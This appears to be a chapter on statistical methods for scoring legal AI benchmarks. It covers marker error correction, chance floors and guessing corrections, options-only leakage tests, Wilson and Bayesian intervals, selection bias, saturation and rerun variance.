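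4. Put 20 questions in a tuning half and 20 in a testing half, keeping both answers to a question together.
5. Adjust the model's instructions and pass mark on the tuning half only. Then run it once on the testing half.
6. Count its correct passes, wrong passes, correct fails and wrong fails, separately for A and B.
7. Use those error rates to correct the scores on the full set.

*Beyond Case Law* (2026) publishes the four counts for a model that marked GPT-4o's answers to questions about statutes. Two of the researchers supplied the human verdicts, working from official answers.

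| | Human: correct | Human: incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Model: correct | 61.2% | 0.9% |
| Model: incorrect | 10.8% | 27.1% |

The model agreed with the humans on 88.3% of answers, but most of its mistakes were failing answers that the humans passed. It passed 62.1% of the answers and the humans passed 72.0%, so the automatic score was about ten points too low. In *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics*, the model markers were instead more lenient than the lawyers because they confused similar legal concepts.

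*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives the correction. Sensitivity is the share of good answers that the marker passes, here 61.2 / 72.0 = 85%. Specificity is the share of bad answers that it fails, here 27.1 / 28.0 = 97%. Then

true share = (raw share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If this marker passed 55% of another system's answers, the corrected score would be (0.55 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.85 + 0.97 − 1), or about 63%.

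The correction is only as accurate as the estimates of the two error rates. Suppose the testing half contains 40 answers, of which 12 are bad, and the marker fails 11 of the 12. Its estimated specificity is 92%, with a 95% interval from about 65% to 99%. Over that interval, a raw score of 55% corrects to anything from about 40% to 64%, even if the sensitivity is exactly 85%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns of this instability in small samples. It adds that the correction can itself introduce bias when the marker's error rates differ between systems. The sample should therefore include answers from both A and B.

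The separate testing half matters because tuning picks out lucky results along with good ones. If ten versions of the marker's instructions would each agree with the lawyers on 80% of answers in the long run, some will do better than that on a sample of 40 answers by luck, and others worse. If their errors are independent, the best of the ten will agree on about 89% on average. A team that reports that version's result on the same 40 answers will overstate its agreement by about nine points. Real versions make many of the same errors, so the gain from luck is usually smaller. Choosing a pass mark also inflates measured agreement, as it did for HumRightsBench's text-similarity measure.

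A separate testing half doesn't help when the majority verdict hides a real dispute among the lawyers. Akarajaradwong and colleagues also had 26 language models mark their 15 Thai answers. On the three answers that omitted the deciding section, 22 of the models gave marks in or near the range of the two lenient examiners, and none consistently matched the strict one. If a team chooses its marker by agreement with the panel's average, it will choose a lenient one, which will benefit all systems whose answers omit the deciding section.

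## What the 25% chance floor does and does not establish

Multiple-choice items need no marker, but a system can get them right by luck. A system that picks one of four options at random has a 25% chance of getting each item right, which is called the chance floor, and averages 30 correct answers on the 120 invented items.

Few guessers land on exactly 30. The binomial distribution gives the probability of exactly *k* correct guesses on *n* items:

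P(k) = C(n, k) × 0.25ᵏ × 0.75ⁿ⁻ᵏ

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which *k* items are answered correctly. The standard deviation, which measures how far scores typically fall from the average, is √(n × 0.25 × 0.75), or about 4.7 items when *n* is 120. The chance that a guesser reaches a given score or better is the sum of P(k) from that score to the maximum. The table shows the lowest score that has less than a 5% chance of being reached by guessing, first for one guesser and then for the best of ten.

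| Items | Average guesser | One guesser | Best of ten guessers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 9 (45.0%) | 11 (55.0%) |
| 40 | 10 | 16 (40.0%) | 18 (45.0%) |
| 100 | 25 | 33 (33.0%) | 38 (38.0%) |
| 120 | 30 | 39 (32.5%) | 44 (36.7%) |

Systems A and B, with 78 and 87 correct, are far above these scores. Each area of law has only 20 items, though, and System B's 10 correct in criminal law is just one item above the threshold.

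*Exceeding chance level by chance* (Combrisson and Jerbi, 2015) gives a similar table for researchers who train programs to classify brain signals. It shows that these programs can appear 70% accurate at telling two classes apart when the samples are small and the data are pure noise. For four classes, the table lists 40% for 20 samples, 37.5% for 40 and 32% for 100. A result has to exceed these figures, though the caption calls them minimal rates. With 20 samples, a guesser scores 40% or better (at least 8 correct) about 10% of the time.

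### The best of many guessers

If ten systems guess every answer on a 20-item test, each has a 95.9% chance of getting fewer than nine right. The chance that all ten do so is 0.959¹⁰, or 66%, which leaves a 34% chance that at least one gets nine or more. The best score among the ten will average about eight correct answers, or 40%.

A longer test doesn't reduce the number of guessers who do well by luck. On 120 items, the chance that at least one of ten guessers gets 39 or more right is still 33%. But the best guesser's score is lower, averaging about 31%.

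The same thing happens when a team tries many prompts on one model and publishes the best result. Yauney and Mimno (2024), in *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning*, give a formula for the expected best score among any number of random guessers. They ran six small models on 16 tasks, with up to 200 choices of example questions in the prompt, and kept the best score each time. Of 288 best scores, 255 were above the ordinary chance floor, but 56 of those (22%) were no better than the expected best from the same number of guessers. They had chosen hard tasks and compressed the models, so the share should be much lower for leading models. When they applied the formula to another team's results with ten prompts per task, only 3% to 6% of the above-chance scores were no better than the guessers' expected best.

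### Correcting for guessing

If a system knows the answers to a share *k* of the items and guesses on the rest, it will score k + (1 − k)/4 on average. Solving for *k* gives the correction for guessing:

k = (score − 0.25) / 0.75

Correcting for guessing lowers System A's score from 65% to 53% and System B's from 72.5% to 63%. Subtracting a third of a point for each wrong answer gives the same result. A blind guesser gets, on average, one item right for every three wrong, so A's 42 wrong answers imply that 14 of its 78 right answers were lucky guesses, leaving 64 of 120. Kanzow, Schmidt and Kanzow (2023), in *Scoring Single-Response Multiple-Choice Items*, found 21 ways of scoring such items in the literature and traced this method to 1924.

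The correction assumes that a system either knows the answer or guesses blindly, so its result can be too high or too low. A system that could always rule out two distractors, but never choose between the other two options, would score 50%. Its corrected score would imply that it knew a third of the answers, although it knew none of them outright. A system that consistently applies the German rule from before 2022 will choose the distractor based on that rule without guessing. If all 42 of A's mistakes were like this, none of its correct answers would have been lucky guesses, and 53% would be too low.

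A team can test the assumption that a system either knows each answer or guesses blindly by giving the system the same questions with more options, which LEXam's format makes easy. If the assumption holds, the score, corrected each time for the new chance floor, will stay about the same as options are added. If the corrected score falls, some of the success with four options probably came from partial knowledge.

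When every system answers every item, correcting for chance never changes their order. In *Effects of Test Length and Scoring Methods*, Pink, Meisel and colleagues (2026) confirmed in simulated exams that the same candidates pass or fail with or without the correction, as long as the pass mark moves with the scores. The correction increases B's lead over A from 7.5 points to 10, but it also increases the margin of error by a third, so the evidence for the lead is no stronger.

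The correction for chance is more useful when combining formats with different chance floors. *FactoryBench* (2026), a test about industrial machines, applies it to each format before averaging and keeps below-chance scores as negative numbers.

A test can also let systems decline to answer. If a wrong answer loses a third of a point and abstaining loses nothing, a blind guess scores zero on average. *Check The Scoreboard* (2026) reports results for 31 models under this rule and several others. The penalty changed the ranking little, and the GPT models rarely abstained. For a system that never abstains, the score with this penalty is exactly the corrected score.

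### Scores just above the floor and below it

A system that gets 39 of 120 has probably done something other than guess, but its corrected score is only 10%, and even that may not reflect much legal knowledge. If each item had one silly distractor, like "90 days" in the appeal item, a system that ruled it out and guessed among the other three options would average 40 correct answers.

Human scores are a more demanding comparison than chance. Fan and colleagues gave 30 of LEXam's four-option items on Swiss law to a law student, who scored 60%, and to a jurist at doctoral level, who scored 80%. One person at each level is a weak basis for a standard, but both scores are far above roughly 45%, where luck becomes an unlikely explanation on a 30-item test.

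Scores can also be too low to attribute easily to luck. A guesser gets 21 or fewer of 120 items right only about 3% of the time. A system that scores this low is probably responding to something in the options that leads it to wrong answers. Good distractors make this more likely, because each one represents a mistake that people actually make. *Determining the degree of randomness in multiple-choice question distractors* (2026) measures how far students' wrong answers on a physics test concentrate on options that match known misconceptions.

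In a legal set, likely causes of a score below 25% would be outdated law, wrong keys and a program that misreads the answer letters. If every item had a distractor based on a repealed rule, a system that knew only the old law could score zero. That system would know a good deal of law, and its developers would need to update that knowledge. A team that finds a score of 15% should therefore check which distractors the system chose before describing the result as "at chance".

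### Finding the key without the question

The floor is 25% only for a system that gets no information about the answer from the options. An options-only test checks this by showing the system the options without the question. *Artifacts or Abduction* (2024) reports an early test of this kind, in which language models beat a simple baseline in 11 of 12 cases using the options alone.

Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, applied the test to law. UA-JudgeExam consists of 11,990 four-option items, with official keys, that Ukraine's Higher Qualification Commission of Judges published in 2024 for its appellate judge exam. One question asks what a child under 14 may do independently. The key is "perform minor everyday transactions", and one distractor is "perform various everyday transactions". Anyone who knows the Civil Code will recognise the first phrase without seeing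 the question.

Ovcharov first tried some simple rules, then showed Claude Haiku 4.5 the options alone, in eight random orders per item.

| Method | Correct |
|---|---|
| Random guess | 25.0% |
| Shortest option | 25.3% |
| Longest option | 27.8% |
| Always A | 28.9% |
| Option with the most words | 30.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, options only | 38.3% |

Haiku's success was concentrated in certain items. It chose the keyed answer in all eight orders of the options for 1,419 items, whereas random guessing would do so for 0.2 items on average. It never chose the keyed answer for another 3,517 items.

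Ovcharov also tested whether the keys stood out as quotations, by searching 280,059 editions of Ukrainian laws for the opening words of each option. The search produced an answer only when exactly one option appeared in the laws, which happened for 19.6% of items, and about 65% of those answers were correct. The reported accuracy of 12.8% counts all the other items as wrong. Ovcharov concludes from this below-chance figure that quotation is not the mechanism, but guessing on the other items would raise accuracy to about 33%, higher than every simple rule in the table. A separate check found no clear sign that models did better when the key was a quotation, but it covered only about 200 items, so quotation may still explain part of Haiku's score.

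### Why filtering did not remove the problem

To remove items that a model can answer without seeing the question, Ovcharov deleted every item for which Haiku chose the correct answer from the options alone in at least five of the eight option orders. A guesser would do this 2.7% of the time. On the remaining 8,128 items, Haiku's options-only score fell to 20.4%, below the 25% chance floor, because the filter had kept items on which Haiku tends to choose a wrong option.

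GPT-5.6, which had no part in the filtering, still answered 51.5% of the remaining items correctly with the question hidden. It scored 78.9% on a sample of the deleted items, so it would have scored about 60% on the whole collection. The filter removed items with clues that Haiku could use but left many with clues that only a stronger model could use.

Part of an options-only score can come from a preference for certain letters. Llama 3.1 8B scored 29.2% on the filtered items, but it answered A 92% of the time, and A was the key in 29% of the items. The score expected from letter preference alone is the share of answers at each letter multiplied by the share of keys at that letter, summed over the four letters. For Llama this is 28.7%, half a point below its actual score, so letter preference can account for most of what looks like a small leak.

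| Model | Options only | From position habit | Excess, before rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 51.5% | 25.0% | 26.5 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 49.3% | 25.3% | 24.0 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 34.9% | 24.4% | 10.5 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.0% | 23.8% | 8.1 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.2% | 28.7% | 0.5 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.4% | 24.7% | −4.3 points |

The other 13 models had an excess of 3.1 points or less. If a set has equal numbers of correct answers at A, B, C and D, as the invented set does, any habit of guessing by position yields exactly 25% on average, so the correction is unnecessary.

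Ovcharov confirmed the result for three models by moving the key of each of 400 items through all four positions. A model that ignores the content will choose each position at some fixed rate. Those rates add up to 100%, so its average over the four positions must be 25%, however strongly it prefers one position. Sonnet strongly preferred the last option, scoring 12.2% when the key was at A and 65.0% when it was at D, but it still averaged about 36%. GPT-5.6 had almost no preference and averaged 50%.

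The questions and keys had been public since July 2024, so the models might have remembered them. To test this, Ovcharov hid one distractor per item and asked the models to reproduce it, since nobody can work out an examiner's invented wording from the law. Gemini reproduced 8.6% of the hidden distractors almost word for word and GPT-5.4 reproduced 6.4%, which suggests some exposure. But when answering without the question, neither model did better on the items whose distractors it could reproduce. The intervals are wide, roughly 17 to 19 points either way, so memory could still explain a little of the excess over chance.

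Filtering has also failed outside Ukrainian law. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to pick the correct answer from the options alone. It scored 87% on HellaSwag, a general test, and 93% on GoldenSwag, a subset that other researchers had selected to reduce such problems.

### Rewriting the options

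Replacing the distractors can also fail to remove clues from the options. Ovcharov replaced the distractors in 197 items with the correct answers to other questions, so that every option was real law. Sonnet's options-only score fell from 38.6% to 16.8%. Because this is well below the 25% expected by chance, it shows that the options still contain a clue, and a model that used it in the other direction might do much better. Ovcharov considers the new set just as exploitable as the old one, because an adversary could do the opposite of what the model chooses. But that strategy gains very little with four options, since avoiding Sonnet's choice and guessing among the other three would score about 28% (83.2% / 3).

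Distractors written by a language model may also make the correct answer easier to guess without the question. MMLU-Pro extends MMLU from four options to ten, using extra distractors written by GPT-4 Turbo. Without the questions, Chandak and colleagues' trained model scored 39% on MMLU and 41% on MMLU-Pro. Corrected for the different chance floors of 25% and 10%, those scores are 19% and 34%.

LEXam gave a very different result. With the question hidden, GPT-5.6 and Sonnet each scored 22.8% on its 1,655 four-option items. With the question shown, they scored 80.8% and 64.2%. The options only refer to numbered statements in the question, so a model can't recognise the answer from the options alone. The 22.8% shows no sign of a leak. It is slightly lower than random guessing would typically produce, perhaps because the models favour certain answer positions, an effect Ovcharov did not subtract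 here.

### When success without the question reflects knowledge

An options-only score above 25% does not always mean that an item is bad. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, read the reasoning that models wrote when they saw only the options. Some of it relied on shallow clues, such as picking the "messiest" number. More often the models recalled facts, eliminated false options or tried to reconstruct the missing question. On school science items, their reconstructed questions matched the originals in 83% of cases where they chose the correct answer and 9% where they didn't. Written reasoning may not reflect how a model reached its answer, and Balepur and colleagues treat it as soft evidence.

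The same could easily happen with the item about the mother's depression. Its options mention physical injury, what most parents suffer, illness and grief. A model that knows the 2022 judgment could guess the question from them and choose the key for the right reason. GPT-5.6's 51.5% on the Ukrainian items probably reflects a good deal of legal knowledge too. Ovcharov did not give the options to any lawyers, so nobody knows how far above 25% they would score.

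Such a score is still a problem for anyone testing whether a system can apply the law to a set of facts. If the system can find the key without reading the facts, a correct answer is no evidence that it used them. *BenchMarker* (2026) separates the two cases by flagging an item only when models find the key from the options and infer a question different from the real one. This method would probably flag an item whose key is simply the longest option, but not the item about the mother. It would also miss items that a system can answer without using the facts, so a team should check for those separately.

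### The same test on 120 items

For the invented set, the team would hide the questions and show each item's options four times, with the correct answer in each position once. It should use several models from different companies, including the strongest available, because Ovcharov's filter failed by relying on one weaker model. The test takes 480 short requests per model, which cost very little.

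Interpreting the result is harder because 120 items are few. If each item appeared once, a score of 39 or more would suggest a leak. The chance of reaching 39 depends on how often the model can really find the key in items of this kind:

| True options-only rate | Chance of scoring 39 or more |
|---|---|
| 25% | 4% |
| 30% | 31% |
| 35% | 75% |
| 40% | 96% |

The test would therefore detect a large leak but usually miss a small one. Showing each item in four positions removes the effect of position bias and reduces the error somewhat. But the four answers to each item are closely related, so the 480 answers are not independent results. Ovcharov's 95% intervals for this method were about three to four points either way on 400 items. They would be about six to seven points either way on 120 items.

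The team should publish the options-only score beside the ordinary one. If System A got 48 of the 120 items right without the questions and 78 with them, seeing the questions added 30 correct answers. If the options had given nothing away, it would have got about 30 right by chance, and a score of 78 would have been a gain of 48. The difference between the two scores is not an exact measure of legal reasoning, because some of the 48 correct answers given without the questions may have come from knowing the law.

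Items that several models answer correctly without seeing the question should go back to a lawyer, who can check whether the key is longer, more carefully phrased or closer to the statute's wording than the distractors. Deleting them automatically would also remove good items. If one model guessed at random, Ovcharov's rule of five correct answers in eight orderings of the options would flag about three of 120 sound items.

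## How precise a single score is

System A got 65% of the 120 items right, but it would probably have scored a little differently on another 120 of the same kind. A buyer wants to know its true accuracy, the share it would get right if the team could ask every question of this kind. A 95% interval is a range for the true accuracy, calculated by a method whose ranges contain the true accuracy in 95% of repeated samples.

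### The usual interval

The calculation starts from the standard error, which measures how far a score typically falls from the true accuracy because of the luck of the draw. For a score *p* on *n* items it is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

A's standard error is √(0.65 × 0.35 / 120), or about 4.4 percentage points. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, because 95% of a bell curve lies within that distance of its centre. A's interval therefore runs from 56.5% to 73.5%.

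The same method works for the weighted averages that a law office might use. With the practice weights from the earlier table, A scored 69.5%. The standard error is the square root of the sum, across the six areas, of each area's squared weight times its p(1 − p)/20. This comes to about 4.5 points, so weighting makes A's score only slightly less precise.

The formula uses the measured score in place of the unknown true accuracy and assumes that scores follow a bell curve. Both shortcuts are reasonable for A, but they fail badly on a short test with a very high or very low score. If a system gets 20 of 20 right, the formula gives √(1 × 0 / 20) = 0, and the interval runs from 100% to 100%, which wrongly implies that 20 questions can prove the system never makes a mistake.

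A system with a true accuracy of 95% will score a perfect 20 out of 20 in 36% of tests, and each time the usual confidence interval will exclude the true value. Across all possible results on 20 items, the interval contains this system's true accuracy only 64% of the time. With 120 items the problem is milder, but the interval still extends above 100% when a system makes one to three mistakes.

### The Wilson interval

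The Wilson interval, which dates from 1927, avoids the first shortcut. It includes every true accuracy that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the measured score, but calculates the standard error from that true accuracy. With *z* = 1.96, the two ends are

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For A, z²/2n is 0.016 and z²/n is 0.032. The centre is (0.65 + 0.016) / 1.032 = 0.645. The margin is 1.96 × √(0.001896 + 0.000067) / 1.032 = 0.084. The interval therefore runs from 56.1% to 72.9%.

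The interval's centre is slightly below 65% because the Wilson formula pulls every score towards 50%, as if the system had answered about four more items and got two of them right. This matters little with 120 items but much more with 20. For a score of 20 out of 20, the formula gives a believable range of 84% to 100%.

For a single area of law, the interval is wide even with the better formula. A's score of 16 out of 20 in family law has an interval from 58% to 92%.

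### The Bayesian interval

A Bayesian calculation starts with a prior, a statement of how likely each possible accuracy was before the test. If every accuracy from 0% to 100% was equally likely, the probabilities after the test follow a Beta distribution whose two parameters are the number of correct answers plus 1 and the number of wrong answers plus 1. For A these are 79 and 43. The middle 95% of this distribution runs from about 56% to 73%, almost the same as the Wilson interval.

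The two intervals mean different things, though. If the test were repeated many times, 95% of the Wilson intervals would contain the true accuracy, but this is not the probability that this particular interval contains it. For the Bayesian interval, there is a 95% probability, given the prior and the answers, that A's true accuracy lies between 56% and 73%. The same curve also gives other probabilities, such as the probability that A's true accuracy exceeds 60% (about 86%).

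The Bayesian approach requires choosing a prior. Treating all accuracies as equally likely is a little odd for four-option items, since it gives a quarter of the probability to systems that do worse than guessing. This assumption has little effect with 120 items, but with five or ten the prior would matter, and the team should state which one it used.

### How the width depends on the number of items

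The table shows intervals for a score of 65% on tests of different lengths.

| Items | Wilson interval | Width in points | Width of the usual interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 43.3% to 81.9% | 38.6 | 41.8 |
| 40 | 49.5% to 77.9% | 28.4 | 29.6 |
| 60 | 52.4% to 75.8% | 23.5 | 24.1 |
| 120 | 56.1% to 72.9% | 16.8 | 17.1 |
| 350 | 59.9% to 69.8% | 9.9 | 10.0 |
| 1,000 | 62.0% to 67.9% | 5.9 | 5.9 |

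Because the standard error shrinks with the square root of *n*, halving the width of the confidence interval takes about four times as many items. Going from 120 items to 480 would cut the width from 17 points to about eight and a half. At 30 to 60 minutes per item, one reviewer would need 240 to 480 hours instead of 60 to 120.

These intervals assume that the items are independent draws from the questions of interest. The invented set has two items per seed case, so A's real uncertainty is probably somewhat larger than its interval suggests. The intervals also don't account for wrong answer keys or a one-sided choice of seed cases, which no formula can detect from the score alone.

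### Testing the intervals by simulation

Nobody knows the true accuracy in a real test, but in a simulation the researcher sets it and can count how often an interval contains it. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, drew 100 true accuracies evenly from 0% to 100%. For each one, they simulated 200 tests at each of four lengths (3, 10, 30 and 100 items), or 80,000 tests in total. "CLT" stands for the central limit theorem, which justifies using the bell curve when there are many items.

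With 100 items, the usual 95% interval contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time, and less often on shorter tests. The Wilson and Bayesian intervals contained it close to 95% of the time at every test length. The "exact" Clopper-Pearson interval contains it at least 95% of the time but is wider than necessary.

The bootstrap, which many researchers use as a safe default, also failed. It draws thousands of new samples from the observed answers and measures how much their scores vary. When all 20 observed answers are correct, every new sample has a perfect score too, so the bootstrap interval has zero width, like the usual interval.

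The simulation gave the Bayesian method an advantage, because Bowyer and colleagues drew the true accuracies from the same even distribution that the method assumes. They therefore repeated it with true accuracies clustered around 17%, 50% or 83%. The Bayesian intervals were then too wide on the shortest tests, which is a safer error than being too narrow, and the problem faded quickly as the number of items grew.

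Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, checked the same methods in a second set of simulations and on real results. For the real results, Arawjo drew small random samples from large benchmarks and treated the full benchmark's score as the true score. The table shows how often nominal 95% intervals contained the true score.

| Items | Usual, simulated | Usual, real results | Wilson, simulated | Wilson, real results |
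|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 69.1% | 84.9% | 95.6% | 96.1% |
| 30 | 80.3% | 90.7% | 95.9% | 95.6% |
| 50 | 87.5% | 92.9% | 95.2% | 95.8% |
| 80 | 90.1% | 94.0% | 96.0% | 96.1% |
| 100 | 91.3% | 94.9% | 94.6% | 96.2% |

The usual interval did worse in the simulations because Arawjo deliberately made them hard. Seven of the 12 simulated pass rates were at most 10% or at least 90%, where the formula is least reliable. For a system like A, with a true accuracy of 65% and tested on 120 items, the usual interval contains the true accuracy about 94% of the time, so a published interval of 56.5% to 73.5% doesn't need correcting.

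The usual method is also sound for large sets. Bowyer and colleagues accept it for benchmarks with thousands of items but give no minimum size, because that depends on the score as well as the number of items. At 1,000 items and a score of 65%, the two intervals in the first table have the same width. A small part of a large benchmark, such as the 26 criminal-law items in the Colombian set, still needs the Wilson interval. Since the Wilson interval is no harder to compute and no worse on large sets, a team may as well use it for everything.

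### A tenancy-law score of 0.481

*Train, Retrieve, or Both?* (Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi, 2026) compares four versions of a system meant to point Ontario tenants and landlords to the provision that governs their question. All four use a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct: on its own, with extra training on questions about the Residential Tenancies Act, with a search of the Act and its main regulation, and with both. The test had 27 real questions from tenant-law websites, and its answer keys still needed a human check.

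| Version | Score | Points out of 27 |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 0.00 | 0 |
| Extra training | 0.148 | 4 |
| Search, best setting | 0.44 | 12 |
| Both, best setting | 0.481 | 13 |

A score of 13 out of 27 gives a 95% Wilson interval from 31% to 66%. This is approximate because an answer with the right section but the wrong subsection earns half a point, so 13 points need not mean 13 correct answers. Half points reduce the spread between items, so an interval that accounted for them would probably be a little narrower.

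Some of the paper's conclusions hold even with an interval this wide. The researchers' target of 0.70 is above the whole interval, so the system almost certainly missed it. Without search, the model scored zero, and the upper end of its interval is 12%, so search clearly helps.

One item moves the score by 0.037. Asaria and colleagues treat differences of one to three items between the versions with search as noise, including the lead of "both" over search alone. They ran each version only once. Their real questions also cluster on a few common provisions, so the score probably overstates how well the system handles rarer ones. On 150 questions that a language model wrote from provisions across the Act, the best version scored 0.327, with an interval of about 0.26 to 0.41. They call this arguably the more representative figure for arbitrary questions.

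They also point out that they picked the winning setting on the same 27 questions, which makes 0.481 "optimistically biased". The main comparison includes seven versions with search, which differ in training, in search software and in whether the model sees five or ten provisions. They scored between 9 and 13 points out of 27, with an average of 39%. If all seven had a true score of 39% and their errors were unrelated, the best would average about 51% by luck alone. But the versions share a model and a set of questions, so many of their errors coincide. If the correlation between their scores were 0.5, the best would average about 48%, which matches the reported result. The results are therefore consistent with no real difference among the seven.

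### Choosing a setting on the test items

The highest of several scores is usually partly due to luck, and the interval around it does not allow for this. The Wilson interval from 31% to 66% would be right for a setting chosen in advance, but its centre is too high for one chosen because it scored best out of seven.

Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated the size of this effect on public rankings. On SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 software tasks and 173 ranked models, they estimated that the leaders' score of 79.2% was inflated by 0.9 points. The leading score rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points. Across 14 benchmarks, the estimates ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points. The inflation is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tasks, so comparing the same models on 120 tasks would inflate the top score by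 roughly 1.8 points.

Small sets are especially risky for choosing prompts, because people try many and the differences are slight. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) used 20 consultations to compare prompts for a model that checks AI-written medical notes. The best new prompts scored five to seven points higher than the old ones, but the gain vanished on 47 other consultations. A small set can also hide a difference. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), two sets of prompts tied at 16 of 24 on the items used for choosing, then differed by ten items on 120 new ones. *HarnessOpt-Bench* (2026) reports that in 115 of 162 attempts to tune the software around an AI agent, the final test score was lower than the best score seen during tuning, though its researchers caution that the tuning and test tasks may also have differed in difficulty.

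The simplest remedy is to split the items, as when testing a model marker. A team with 120 items could use 40 to choose a prompt and 80 for the final score, keeping both items from each seed case in the same group. At a score of 65%, the margin would grow from about 8 points to about 10. That seems acceptable for a score without the bias, as long as the team runs the final test only once. If it changes the prompt after seeing the result and tests again, it is also using the 80 items to choose the prompt.

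Statistical corrections can help a team that cannot spare items for a separate final test. *Post-Selection Confidence Bounds for Prediction Performance* (Rink and Brannath, 2022) gives a method for calculating a lower limit on a model's performance that stays valid even when the model was chosen using the same data. The method needs the item-by-item results of every candidate, including those that were not chosen. At the very least, a team should publish how many settings it tried, so that readers know to discount a score of 0.481 if it was the best of seven.

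### When most systems score above 95%

A small set also stops being informative when systems score close to 100%. On 120 items, a score of 95% means six mistakes, so only seven scores are possible from 95% to 100% inclusive.

| Correct | Score | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 114 of 120 | 95.0% | 90% to 98% |
| 117 of 120 | 97.5% | 93% to 99% |
| 120 of 120 | 100% | 97% to 100% |

The intervals are narrower than A's, but the differences that matter have shrunk even more. Suppose one system is wrong on 4% of questions and another on 2%. A client who relies on the first will get twice as many wrong answers. On a 120-item test, the first would average about five mistakes and the second about two and a half. If their mistakes are unrelated, the worse system will score at least as well as the better one about 23% of the time.

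Wrong keys also matter more when scores are high. In a 120-item test, two wrong keys hardly affect a score of 65%, but they account for two of the six items that separate 95% from a perfect score.

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when the leading models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest achievable. By their index, 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks were highly saturated, and benchmarks with more items tended to be less saturated.

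The figure of 29 depends on how the index is built. The index compares the gap between the first and fifth models with a standard error, but calculates that error as if a benchmark with 10,000 items had only 100. This is meant to keep a few enormous benchmarks from dominating the analysis, but it also makes the leading models look harder to separate than they are. With the real sizes, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category out of five, although their order changed little. The index also doesn't account for how high the scores are, so it can count a benchmark on which all the leading models do equally badly.

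Akhtar and colleagues add that saturation can be good news. If the items are sound and cover the task, systems scoring near 100% may have mastered it. Lawyers can help check this by reading the remaining mistakes, which takes an hour or two when each system has made fewer than six. If the mistakes are real errors of law, the team can write harder items on those points. It should report the new items separately, because adding them to the old average would make every system appear to have got worse.

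## Why related questions and repeated runs add less than they seem to

Getting more answers from the same seed cases makes the usual margin of error far too small, because the formula assumes that every answer is independent of the others. System A scored 65% on 120 items from 60 cases, with a margin of 8.5 points either side, or an interval 17 points wide. New cases take time to find and check, so a team that wants a narrower interval will be tempted to reuse the 60 it already has. Rewording each question, or writing ten questions per case instead of two, would produce 600 items, and the formula would give a margin of 3.8 points. Putting each of the 120 existing items to the model ten times would produce 1,200 answers and a calculated margin of 2.7 points.

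### Which items, and which run

If the team repeated the whole exercise, A's score would change for two reasons. The new set would contain different items, some easier for A and some harder. A might also answer the same item differently, because language models choose their words partly at random. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls these data noise and prediction noise. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, shows how they combine. With *n* items and *K* runs of each, the variance of the score (the square of its standard error) is

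(V_items + V_runs / K) / n

V_items measures how much A's chance of success differs from item to item. V_runs measures how much A's answers to the same item vary between runs, averaged over all items. More runs per item reduce only the uncertainty that V_runs adds to A's score, while more items reduce the uncertainty from both.

Suppose A always gets 60 of the 120 items right, always gets 24 wrong and has an even chance on the other 36. Its average is 65%. V_runs is 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.075, because 30% of the items are toss-ups. V_items is the rest of 0.65 × 0.35 = 0.2275, or 0.1525. Leaving aside for now that the items come in pairs, the margins are:

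| Runs per item | Standard error | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.4 points | 8.5 points |
| 5 | 3.7 points | 7.3 points |
| 10 | 3.7 points | 7.2 points |
| No limit | 3.6 points | 7.0 points |

Miller advises against turning off the randomness by setting a model's temperature to zero. Many models have this setting, and at zero they should always choose the most likely next word. A would then give one fixed answer to each of the 36 toss-up items. If half of those answers were right, A would still score 65%, but the margin would stay at 8.5 points however often the team repeated the test.

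Reruns help more when a model gets many items right on some runs and wrong on others. In one of Miller's examples, the chances of success are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, and unlimited reruns would remove two thirds of the variance. The reduction can be much smaller with real results. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran 16 models five times each on 99 recent programming problems. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on 80% of the problems. Unlimited reruns would have narrowed the interval by 14% for the median model and by 23% at most. The study used a fairly low temperature, and reruns would probably help more at a higher one.

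Models' answers can be less stable on hard legal questions. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) tested three models on 500 questions built from US appeals cases in which one judge dissented, asking each model 20 times who should win each case. Even at temperature zero, Claude 3.5 named different winners on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%. A legal expert read pairs of contradictory answers and found no unsound analysis in them. The answers differed in the weight they gave to the arguments. These models date from 2024 and judges had disagreed about every case, so answers to a test set on settled law should vary much less.

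In the same study, Claude 3.5 agreed with the court in 52.9% of 10,000 answers, pooled from 20 runs of 500 questions. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme give a margin of 0.98 points, which treats the answers as independent, and call the result significantly better than chance. That margin is more than wide enough for a claim about these 500 questions, but for other questions of this kind it should be between 4.1 and 4.4 points, because Claude gave the same answer all 20 times to nearly nine questions in ten. Claude might therefore do no better than chance on new questions. Zhou and colleagues found that the pooled interval in their data was about half as wide as it should be for new problems and about twice as wide as it should be for the 99 problems they tested.

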